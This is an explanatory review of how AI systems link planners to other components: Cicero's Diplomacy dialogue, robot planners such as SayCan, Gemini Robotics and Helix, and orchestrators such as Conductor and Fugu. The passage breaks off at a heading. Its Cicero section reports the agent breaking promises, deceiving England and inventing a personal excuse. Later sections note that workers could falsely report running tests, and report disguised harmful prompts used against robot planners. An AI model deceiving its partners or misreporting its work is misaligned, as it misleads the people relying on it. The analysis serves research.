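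The league games provide better evidence that conversation mattered. The team compared Cicero's final orders with those it would have given before any discussion that turn. Conversation raised the number of successfully coordinated support moves from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with an average of 3.5 for human players.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested the value of conversation in 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The best form of communication gained an average of only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, and the true effect could have been zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres.

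Cicero also played 24 games with human players and won 20. But when it suggested a move that a human had not already planned, the human adopted it only 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for such suggestions from other humans. Cicero's strength seems to have come mostly from its planner.

### What went wrong between the parts

Because the intent is Cicero's real plan, a message to a player it is about to attack may reveal the attack. The filter that estimates a message's value was meant to reduce these leaks. Andrew Goff, a champion player on the team, thought the leaks did little harm. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, he says Cicero performed better even when it openly announced its attacks, since an honest warning makes later promises of peace more believable.

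Hostile plans also gave the dialogue model unfamiliar inputs. People rarely tell their victims about an attack, so the training data contained few messages with a hostile intent. The planner could therefore supply legal moves that the dialogue model had hardly learned to write about. The planner and the dialogue model might each do well in separate tests but still fail together when one player is about to betray another.

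Other failures came from things that an intent can't express. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the planner had little control over when Cicero asked questions, revealed information strategically or explained its actions. The planner could pass only moves to the dialogue model, which produced everything else in a message by imitating people.

This probably explains a strange lie Cicero told. After a technical fault stopped it from playing for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. A list of moves can't convey a technical fault, so the dialogue model produced the kind of excuse a person might give. The team knew that the model invented details about personal life, so they blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but such a list can't cover every excuse.

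Cicero could also stay silent when its plan depended on another player's help, because the separate model that controlled when to send messages didn't take the intent as input. The team added a rule that made Cicero try to send a message whenever its initial plan involved joint action with another player. After the first two game years, this rule applied to at least one player on 65.5% of turns.

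### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues write that they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In a Reddit question-and-answer session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind and not do what it had discussed, but that it did not intentionally lie.

In *AI Deception* (2023), Park, Goldstein and colleagues examined the game transcripts and concluded that this was untrue. In their main example, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In the same game, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.

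Cicero can break a promise even if every message matches its plan at the time. Suppose it plans to support England and tells England so. Germany then offers a better deal, the planner recalculates, and Cicero promises its support to Germany. At the end of the turn it supports Germany, and England loses a fleet. Cicero has no component that tracks its promises or warns other players when its plan changes.

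Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero planned the attack before it reassured England. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that the plan could have changed after every message, which would make each message accurate when sent. The author considers this an absurd excuse for deception and thinks the effect on the other player matters more than what happened inside the program.

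The published design suggests less absurd explanations. To reply quickly in league games, the team used a separate machine for the conversation with each player, and another to update Cicero's orders. The machines responded to events independently, and a new message from Germany didn't interrupt the machine writing to England. Two machines could therefore have been working from different plans at the same time.

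An intent also can't represent a conditional promise, such as defending England if someone invades. It contains only orders for Cicero and the recipient, so an intent for a message to England would leave out what Germany was about to do. Promises about later turns are even less closely tied to the planner, because those moves come from the model that imitates humans. Cicero could offer peace for the following spring without the planner evaluating it. Readers can't tell from the transcripts alone which of these happened in the North Sea.

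Cicero could still count as deceptive under Park and colleagues' definition, which covers any system that systematically produces false beliefs in others while pursuing something other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. The filter that estimates a message's value makes such behaviour more likely because it favours messages that lead the recipient to act in ways that suit Cicero's plan. A message can do this by leaving out a planned attack, without saying anything false about it.

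The examples show that Cicero broke agreements, but not how often. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the moves players committed to with their final orders. They found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans. Humans broke commitments in 1.2% of their messages to Cicero and 1.5% of those to other humans.

These percentages make Cicero look more reliable than it was, because it wrote about twice as many messages as a human player. Counting messages to all recipients, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game, and each human broke about 1.4. Only about half of the cases that the software flagged were real, and the software couldn't detect a broken alliance or a deception that developed over a long conversation, so it would probably have missed much of what happened in the North Sea. The measurements suggest that Cicero broke its word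 about as often as people did, but this estimate is very uncertain.

The human players, however, judged 14.4% of Cicero's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. But they knew some of their opponents were programs, and they were very bad at spotting lies. They correctly identified only five in the messages between humans.

Human players also lied more to Cicero than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report rates of 3.7% for lies to Cicero and 0.6% for lies to other humans, but they divide both counts by all the messages that humans sent. Dividing each count by the number of messages sent to that kind of player gives about 5.3% and 2.0%.

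Meta's claim is easiest to defend if it means only that each message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent. But an ally who has left a border undefended needs Cicero to keep that plan until the end of the turn, and the design never required that.

### Later Diplomacy agents

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) later developed, in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a text description of the board that lets ordinary language models negotiate and play the full game without fine-tuning. A model with 24 billion weights could reliably finish games. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. Builders who use this approach don't have to label millions of messages, but they lose the separate plan that Cicero's filters could compare with each message.

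Other work has concentrated on either the moves or the conversation. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to choose moves in games without conversation, and uses Cicero as an opponent. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) examines the conversations, because much of the earlier work on language models had emphasised who won. It uses a language model to classify negotiating tactics and studies how they relate to success.

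The agents in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, published within weeks of Cicero, negotiate joint plans through a formal protocol instead of free conversation. An agreement can be a binding contract, which an ally can rely on without trusting the agent that made it. However, the agents can agree only on what the protocol can express.

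## Robots that join a language model to learned motor skills

The rules of Diplomacy determine exactly what happens to every order Cicero submits, but a robot that tries to pick up a sponge may drop it or find that there is no sponge. A language model can work out from text that a sponge would help clean up a spill, but it has no experience of what a particular robot can do. The robot's motor skills come from practice on the robot and don't include working out how to deal with a spill. Engineers have used menus of skills, written commands and learned vectors to connect language models to motor skills.

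### SayCan's product rule

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, described SayCan, a Google system that let a mobile robot with one arm carry out requests in an office kitchen. The robot had a menu of short skills. Each skill came with a text label such as "find a sponge", a trained policy that moves the robot, and a value function, which estimates the probability that the skill would succeed if the robot started it now. SayCan works in a loop:

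1. The program gives the language model the request and the steps taken so far, laid out as a numbered plan.
2. For each skill on the menu, the language model supplies the probability that the skill's label comes next in the plan.
3. The value function supplies each skill's probability of success.
4. The program multiplies the two numbers, and the robot carries out the skill with the highest product.
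5. The program adds that skill's label to the plan and starts again, until the winning label is "done".

The product comes from splitting the chance of progress into two cases:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress | success) + P(failure) × P(progress | failure)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second term is zero. They also assume that a successful skill makes progress with the probability that the language model gives its label. If *i* is the instruction, *s* is the state of the robot and the room, and ℓ is the label, this leaves

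P(progress | *i*, *s*, ℓ) ∝ P(success | *s*, ℓ) × *p*(ℓ | *i*)

The rule therefore assumes that a skill's chance of success does not depend on what the user wanted, and that the usefulness of a successful skill does not depend on the state of the room.

Suppose a user says "bring me a sponge" and there is no sponge in view.

| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
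| Pick up the sponge | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

Using the language model's scores alone, the robot would have tried to pick up a sponge that isn't there. When each score is multiplied by the skill's chance of success, the robot looks for a sponge instead. Once a sponge is in front of it, the chance of picking one up might rise to 0.9, and the robot would choose that skill.

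The independence assumption can fail when the robot is already holding a sponge. The language model might give "find a sponge" a probability of 0.3 and "bring it to you" 0.05, because its prompt doesn't include what the robot is holding. If both skills have a 0.9 chance of success, the robot will look for another sponge.

### What the value function added

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, using PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Three people judged each plan and each attempt to carry it out, and at least two had to agree before either counted as a success. The robot had learned its skills in a mock kitchen, so testing it in a real kitchen was harder.

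| Version | Correct plan | Successful execution |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% |
| Without the value function | 67% | not reported |

Moving to the real kitchen barely affected the plans but made the movements much less reliable.

In the planning results, this kind of grounding cut errors from 33% to 16%, a more modest gain than the near doubling of performance claimed in the paper's introduction. The value function helped most with 11 instructions that began with the robot at different stages of a task. SayCan planned seven of these correctly with the value function and two without it. On the 15 longest tasks, the difference was one instruction.

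The language model was necessary too. When the team gave the whole instruction directly to the motor policy, the robot completed none of the 101 tasks. Replacing PaLM with a smaller language model, FLAN, reduced the execution success rate in the mock kitchen from 74% to 61%. The team didn't have to retrain any motor skill to make this swap, because the language model only had to score labels.

### Where the menu and the product fall short

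The robot can only use the skills on its menu. To add a skill, engineers have to supply a policy, a value function and an example for the prompt. The team did this for opening and closing drawers, and SayCan then planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but carried out only 33% of them. The fixed menu also has a safety benefit, because the language model can't make the robot attempt anything its builders left off.

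Nothing checks the two scores before the robot acts on them. Suppose the value function mistakenly gives "pick up the sponge" 0.9 when there is no sponge. The product is 0.54, which beats 0.27, so the robot closes its gripper on air. The program then adds "pick up the sponge" to the plan as if it had succeeded, and the language model is likely to score delivering the sponge highest next. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan may not get the feedback it needs when a skill fails. They cite follow-up work by Huang and colleagues that adds reports from success detectors to the language model's prompt.

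The value function could also be wrong because it may estimate the chance of success for a somewhat different policy from the one that moved the arm. The policies that moved the robot most reliably were trained to imitate human demonstrations, while the value functions were trained with reinforcement learning, much of it in simulation.

SayCan's rule also requires the language model's output probabilities, so an engineer couldn't apply it directly to a closed model whose provider withholds them.

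### Gemini Robotics and written commands

Newer planners can take images of the room as input. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Abdolmaleki, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of models from Google DeepMind. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, reasons about images and text and can use tools such as web search. The motor model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement. The planner calls the motor model as a tool and can phrase the instruction in any words.

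In the paper's example, a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London. The planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends the command "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The motor model divides this command into movements of a few seconds each, and can write notes such as "move the gripper to the left" before it acts. The planner uses the result to determine when to send the next command or change the plan.

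In SayCan, selecting a skill always started that skill. When the planner instead sends a written command, the motor model may misinterpret it. The planner also gets no estimate of whether the motor model will succeed, so it has to infer this from the images and any information it was given about the robot.

Google DeepMind has kept this division of work in later versions. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner that tracks progress through tasks lasting several minutes, and a motor model that controls a whole humanoid. In November 2026 the company released a newer motor model, which Parada describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) as the company's most capable yet.

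The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports on a trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The planner tracked the workflow, while the motor model moved the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets into containers. The success rate was 96%, but the company didn't disclose the number of attempts, and 24 successes out of 25 would be much weaker evidence than 960 out of 1,000. The figure also covers both models together, so it doesn't show how much the planner contributed.

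### How much a planner helps

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared their system with and without the planner on eight long tasks. The motor model alone scored at most 44% for progress, while the full system often scored near 80%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of tasks, since three required a web search, which the planner handled.

They also replaced the specialised planner with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model, and sorted the failed steps by cause.

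| Cause of failure | General planner | Specialised planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| Motor model failed to complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Most of the improvement came from better plans and instructions. The motor model also had fewer failures, although the team hadn't changed it. Clearer instructions may have been easier to carry out, or the difference may be due to chance.

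Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, giving every version the same motor model and the same request. Each percentage for the simulated two-armed robot comes from 1,000 attempts.

| Test | No planner | Simple planner | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 69.6% | 69.6% | 78.2% |
| Long tasks | 25.3% | 40.6% | 67.1% |
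| Indirect instructions | 50.9% | 66.5% | 80.9% |
| Fruits placed correctly by a real robot | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, which resemble the motor model's training examples. It helped on tasks that required dividing the work into steps or interpreting a request such as "put the object you pour coffee in on plate".

In simulation, the best planner received exact information about which objects were touching, which ordinary robots don't have. For the real robot, Hu and colleagues replaced this information with boxes that a model drew around the objects in the camera image. The planner still helped a lot, but they ran only five trials on the real robot.

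The best planner also reasoned before answering, relied on a separate check to detect when a step had succeeded, and had notes from earlier attempts. To produce the notes, Hu and colleagues ran the system ten times on a task, then had a model summarise what the motor model could do. The notes served some of the same purpose as SayCan's value function, but in prose rather than as a number. A record of the current attempt hardly helped.

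Larger planners did no better than small ones in this study, but a larger motor model followed instructions better. Abdolmaleki and colleagues got a big improvement from a better planner, but their planner had extra training in physical reasoning and their tasks required more outside knowledge, so the two results are compatible.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the main comparison with models from other developers. They combined planners from the Qwen family with π0.5, a motor model from the company Physical Intelligence. The success rate rose from 43.3% without a planner to 70.0% with a simple planner and 83.8% with the best one. This is good evidence that written commands can join models that were never trained together.

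In the same experiment, fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction reduced its success rate with a planner from 73.3% to 32.0%, which was lower than the original model's rate without a planner. The fine-tuned model responded less to other instructions, so the planner's commands had less effect. Cicero had a related problem when its planner supplied hostile intents that were rare in the dialogue model's training. A robotics team that improves its motor model at one job should therefore test it again with the planner's actual commands.

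All these robots worked in scenes that stayed still while the planner ran. Hu and colleagues assumed that delays wouldn't matter much, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that a slow judgement of success is often out of date when it arrives. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents faster decisions as a main aim of the newer planner. In a kitchen where people keep moving things, a slow planner could help less than these results suggest.

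### Helix and the learned vector

*Helix*, by the robotics company Figure, describes a different way to connect the models. A slow network, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights, takes in camera images, the robot's position and a person's command. It compresses everything relevant to the task into one vector and passes this to a fast network, which controls the robot's upper body. According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the slow network runs 7 to 9 times a second, and the fast one has 80 million weights and issues 200 commands a second. That is about 25 commands for each vector. By comparison, Hu and colleagues recommend consulting a text planner every 4 to 8 seconds.

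Figure trains the two networks together. When the robot's predicted movement differs from the movement in a training example, training traces the error back through the vector and adjusts both networks. So the slow network learns to put information in the vector that helps the fast one move the robot correctly. This might include how firmly to grip a cup or which side to approach it from, which a short written command would usually leave out.

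The training examples also need written commands, so Figure had another model watch video clips of the robot and write the command that would have produced each movement, much as Cicero's developers labelled old messages with intents. A user can therefore give Helix a command in words, but nobody can read how the slow network has interpreted it, because no one assigned meanings to the numbers in the vector.

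Joint training also makes it harder to replace just one of the networks. Suppose the vector had only two numbers, and in one trained pair the first meant "use the left hand" and the second "use the right hand". Another pair, trained from a different random start, might reverse them. If engineers combined one pair's slow network with the other's fast network, a vector of (0.9, 0.1) would move the wrong hand. Real vectors are much longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings, so engineers would normally have to train the new combination.

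*GR00T N1* (2025) describes an open model for humanoid robots that links networks in the same way as Figure's system. A vision-language module feeds a separate motor module, and the developers also trained the two together.

### Choosing between words and vectors

There is a good argument that joint training produces a better fit, but little evidence of how much better. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a newer system that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run with no human help. This suggests that a robot can manage some long tasks without written commands between its parts, but a demonstration gives no success rate. Hu and colleagues' results don't show how much joint training helps either, because all their planners used text. A fair test would train two versions on the same robot and the same data and change only the link between the networks.

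The advantages of text are easier to demonstrate. An operator can log every command, let a person approve the risky ones and try a new planner without retraining the motor model. She can also automatically block any command containing the word "knife", although this filter would miss other wordings. A harmless command can still lead to a harmful movement, as when a robot told to put a cup on the table knocks a glass off it.

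The planner can act as a more flexible filter by refusing to pass on dangerous requests. Google DeepMind tested this with several hundred harmful prompts disguised as ordinary ones. 凤凰网 reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of these attacks and that Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, resisted 99.5%. About one disguised request in 200 would still get past the newer model, and an attacker can make repeated attempts.

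Some links use numbers with fixed physical meanings instead of words or learned vectors. In *CLIFT* (2026), a humanoid's motor model outputs target angles for the arms and hands, a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separately trained controller converts these into commands for every joint while keeping the robot balanced. Because the meanings are fixed, a few lines of code could cap the walking speed sent to the controller at half a metre per second. The controller could still make the robot stumble, since the cap would apply only to its input.

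A robot can use several of these links at once. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) cites one system that places a planner above existing motor policies, and another in which a general agent writes programs and issues the robot's commands itself. If an operator wants to supervise the robot, it makes sense to use words for steps that last several seconds and a learned vector for the movements within each step. She would lose little by being unable to read the vector, because no person could review a command that changes eight times a second.

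## Conductor and Fugu: a small model that directs larger ones

A planner that sends written commands to a robot's motor model could also send them to other language models. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025), Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, most of whom work at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a model with 7 billion weights, called the Conductor, to do this. The Conductor is an orchestrator, meaning it divides a task and assigns the pieces to other models. Its workers, which all stayed frozen, were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and three open-weight models with 27 to 32 billion weights. An adviser like the one Asawa and colleagues trained writes hints for a single model, but the Conductor also chooses which models to use and what each one sees.

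### A workflow with three workers

The Conductor reasons about a question and then writes three lists that describe a workflow of up to five steps. The lists set which worker handles each step, what its subtask is and which earlier answers it can see. In the final version, a worker sees either all the earlier subtasks and answers or none. Nielsen and colleagues also tried letting the Conductor pick individual answers to share, but this didn't improve its scores.

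In one of the paper's examples, a ticket costs $20. Susan buys four at a 25% discount, Pam buys five at a 30% discount, and the user asks how much more Pam pays. The Conductor wrote this workflow, shown here with the correct result of each step.

| Step | Worker | Subtask | Earlier answers shown | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model 1 | Work out the cost of Susan's tickets | None | $60 |
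| 2 | Model 2 | Work out the cost of Pam's tickets | None | $70 |
| 3 | Model 3 | Find the difference | All | $10 |

The user receives the last worker's answer. If Model 1 left out the discount and answered $80, Model 3 would answer that Pam pays $10 less, unless it corrected the mistake, which its subtask doesn't tell it to check for.

The wording of a subtask can also cause trouble. A smaller Conductor with 3 billion weights instructed one worker to give its result without explanations or steps, then assigned another to verify it, so the second worker had no reasoning to examine.

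### Learning from the final answer

During training, the Conductor gets a reward of 0 if a program can't read its three lists, 0.5 if the lists are readable but the final answer is wrong, and 1 if the answer is right. Rewarding a readable plan makes sense because formatting errors have often broken systems of this kind. *MASLab* (2025) found that when an earlier system, AgentVerse, ran on a model with 14 billion weights, more than half of its failures on two of three tests came from output in the wrong format.

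Nielsen and colleagues trained the Conductor on 960 problems with known answers, covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. At each of 200 training steps, the Conductor wrote 64 workflows for each of four problems, or 51,200 in all. The prompt identified the workers by number instead of name, so the Conductor had to learn their strengths by trial and error.

The training compares the 64 workflows for a problem with one another. Each workflow's advantage is

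*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where *r* is its own reward. Suppose 32 workflows give the right answer, 24 give a wrong one and 8 are unreadable. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.35, so the advantages are about +0.90, −0.54 and −1.98. Training makes workflows with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and it pushes hardest against the unreadable ones. If all 64 succeed, every advantage is zero and the Conductor learns nothing from that problem.

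This works without any access to the workers' internals. Let π(*w*) be the probability that the Conductor writes workflow *w*, and let *R*(*w*) be the average reward when the workers carry it out. The Conductor's expected reward is

*J* = Σ π(*w*) *R*(*w*)

The workers are frozen, so changing the Conductor's weights changes π but not *R*. The gradient of *J* is therefore the average of *R*(*w*) ∇log π(*w*) over the workflows the Conductor writes. A trainer can estimate this gradient by running workflows and recording the rewards, then use it to adjust the Conductor's own probabilities. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explicitly treat frozen workers as part of the environment, much as a program learning to play a game treats the game. Figure, by contrast, trains Helix by tracing errors back through both of its networks, which would be impossible if one belonged to another company.

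The drawback is that the Conductor learns about its workers only from their past results. If a provider replaces a model with a new version, *R* changes, and what the Conductor has learned may no longer suit its current workers.

### Results against its own workers

Nielsen and colleagues first compared the Conductor with the best scores they could find or produce for each worker, with no limits on reasoning.

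| Test | Conductor | Best single worker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 99.4 | 99.0 (GPT-5) |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 94.1 | 93.5 (GPT-5) |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 44.8 | 42.2 (GPT-5) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.9 | 82.9 (GPT-5) |
| AIME25 (competition mathematics) | 93.3 | 90.8 (GPT-5) |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 37.9 | 37.5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.5 | 84.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
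| Average | 77.3 | 74.8 (GPT-5) |

The Conductor led on every test, but by small margins. Its lead on GPQA Diamond was about five of 198 questions. Using the best worker for each test would have given an average of 75.8, so about 1 point of the Conductor's 2.5-point average lead could come from knowing which model suits which test.

The single workers also answered alone, while the Conductor's workflows averaged about three steps. In a more equal comparison, Nielsen and colleagues limited every worker to 4,096 tokens per answer and set its reasoning as low as possible. They gave the single workers either five times the token limit or five chances to revise. The Conductor averaged 72.4 on four tests, compared with 67.6 for the best single worker, Gemini with the longer limit, and 64.5 for the best self-revising worker, GPT-5.

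This larger lead seems to depend on limiting the workers' reasoning. On the same four tests without those limits, the Conductor averaged 80.5 and GPT-5 79.4. A workflow lets a model that barely reasons work through a problem in stages, much of which a model with a full reasoning budget can already do alone.

On MMLU, the Conductor was more accurate than a majority vote among five GPT-5 answers and cost less, at $0.009 per question compared with $0.014. Its average cost across the four kinds of training problem was $0.024. That was half the cost of mixture-of-agents, a method in which one model combines answers from all the others, but nearly twice that of another system, MASRouter. The paper's claim that only one rival was cheaper contradicts its own cost figures.

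### Why the Conductor beats its workers

The variety of workers mattered more than the division of labour. On three tests, GPT-5 alone averaged 68.6, a Conductor that could call only GPT-5 averaged 69.8, and a Conductor with the full pool averaged 72.9. Weak models occasionally helped too. GPT-5 often broke BigCodeBench's formatting rules, and the Conductor sometimes fixed this by giving the last step to the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

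Custom instructions helped mainly with programming. When Nielsen and colleagues retrained the Conductor to send every worker the same instruction, "Solve the user question", its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3 to 58.6 under the token limit. Its scores on the other three tests each fell by less than a point.

Nielsen and colleagues also gave the Conductor's job to larger models without training them for it. With the three strongest workers available, Gemini averaged 71.6 and GPT-5 70.0 on four tests, compared with 75.6 for the Conductor. Most of the gap came from LiveCodeBench, and the Conductor had trained on an older version of that test. Gemini did as well as the Conductor on AIME25 and GPQA Diamond. Nielsen and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger models misjudging which worker is good at what. But they say they used the same prompt, which numbers the workers instead of naming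 them, so the larger models may have had little basis for judging them.

To prepare the Conductor for a changing pool of workers, the researchers briefly trained it further, giving it only a random selection of workers for each question. It then performed as well as before when limited to the three commercial models. When limited to open-weight models, it beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under the token limit. This is useful for an operator who can't send data to certain companies.

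In the recursive version, the Conductor receives its workflow's final answer and can either accept it by writing three empty lists or plan another workflow. This raised its average on three tests from 61.9 to 63.0. It solved about three more of BigCodeBench's 148 problems and two more GPQA questions, and its AIME25 score didn't change. On BigCodeBench, it shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini in the second round.

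### What the reward leaves out

The Conductor earns the same reward for a five-step workflow as for a one-step workflow that reaches the same answer, even if the longer one costs ten times as much. It still learned to use fewer steps for easy questions. Liu and colleagues add a reward for lower cost. Their orchestrator tries several continuations from the same point in a task, and those that cost less than the average get a positive score. It also plans each stage after getting the results of the previous one, whereas the Conductor plans the whole workflow before any worker has answered. On seven benchmarks, their system beat the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points and was 1.16 to 1.59 times as efficient.

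The Conductor's reward also doesn't depend on whether the workers' messages to one another are truthful. A worker could report testing code that it never ran, and the workflow would still receive a reward of 1 if the code passed. This is a serious gap if one agent's cheating can spread to others.

The reward also doesn't depend on how the workers reached the answer. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time and then gets the full reward. The last worker might solve the problem without using the earlier workers' output. The Conductor sometimes even delegates its own job to a worker, for instance by prompting Gemini to write the subtasks. An operator can read every plan, but a sensible plan and a right answer don't prove that the plan produced the answer.

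The training also requires tasks with known correct answers, so the operator of the travel agent could train an orchestrator to find the cheapest flight in a fixed timetable, but not to negotiate politely with hotels.

### From Conductor to Fugu

Sakana AI has since turned the research into a commercial service. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes the two models the company released in June 2026, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. A customer sends a request as if to a single model, and the orchestrator calls other models.

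Fugu is the faster one. It picks a single worker for each input and writes no plan. A small added layer turns Fugu's activations into a score for every worker. Sakana ran all the workers several times on problems with known answers, then trained Fugu to favour those with the highest average rewards. The formula that turns token scores into probabilities also turns these averages into target probabilities for Fugu. If three workers average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the temperature is 0.3, the targets are 67%, 24% and 9%. Sakana then refined Fugu on long coding tasks, where it can pick a different worker at every turn, by testing many slightly altered copies of Fugu and averaging the most successful ones.

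Fugu-Ultra plans workflows of up to five steps and learns from the same three rewards as the Conductor. Its workers can also use tools, which led to what Sakana calls orchestration collapse, where the first worker to act set the direction for the others, so the later ones added little. To prevent this, Sakana hides each worker's actions from the others within a workflow, except where sharing is part of the plan. Workers can still see earlier workflows in the same conversation, so they don't keep repeating the same searches.

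One recorded task shows the benefit of a separate check. GPT-5.5 built a software server and ran a test that seemed to show it was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then had Claude Opus 4.8 list the risks in this work, and Opus found that the test had reached a leftover server instead of the new one. GPT-5.5 used the findings to finish the job correctly.

The June pool included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It didn't include Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos Preview, which were not publicly accessible. Sakana reports results on 11 benchmarks, including these:

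| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of the three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro (software engineering) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| MRCRv2 (finding details in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 |

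Fugu-Ultra beat all three workers on seven benchmarks, tied on one and fell behind the best worker on three. On SWE Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 alone scored about ten points higher than Fugu. Most of the workers' scores came from their providers, who may have used different test software, and this could explain part of any gap.

Sakana also had each system run 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Each system had only three runs, and this difference is smaller than the variation between runs, although Sakana calls the gains consistent.

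Sakana AI released two more models on 11 September 2026. Its *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) presents Fugu Max as the cheaper one, with a larger pool that includes many open-weight models, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Fugu Ultra v2 had the best or joint-best score on five of eight benchmarks, one of them Sakana's own internal test. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, it scored 48.3, while Fable 5 scored 29.5. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra were not in its pool, so it was not passing questions to them.

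All these scores come from Sakana or the workers' providers, so they are weaker evidence than independent tests would be. Sakana advertises the pool as swappable, and customers can exclude particular providers. But Sakana AI's documentation, *Sakana Fugu*, says the company retrains its orchestrators as new models appear, so swapping models may take more work than "swappable" suggests. The Decoder points out that Fugu would also have fewer options if several leading providers restricted access at once, and that the launch announcement doesn't say how much the orchestration increases token use.

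### When a team does worse than one model

Dividing a task can also make the results much worse. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Depending on the team, the agents worked separately, debated, took orders from an orchestrator, or both debated and took orders. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same cap on total rounds of work. The table shows success rates averaged over the models.

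| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% |

The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3%. The software and command-line results come from only 20 problems per configuration, so their small differences mean little, but the gains in finance and the losses in Minecraft are too large to dismiss.

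The run records suggest why. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent was needed, and the messages between them used up the budget. In the financial task, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations, without waiting for each other.

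Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is uncertain because one of the two coefficients used to calculate it is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and because extra agents slightly improved results on the office tasks, where the single-agent success rate was already 63%. Their finding that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times is easy to misread because it estimates the extra work caused by poor coordination, not the rate of failed tasks, which rose only about 1.1 to 1.3 times across the teams.

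The Conductor has an advantage over these fixed teams because it can leave a task undivided. For a simple reading question, it wrote a workflow with one worker and one step.

### Coordination or just more attempts

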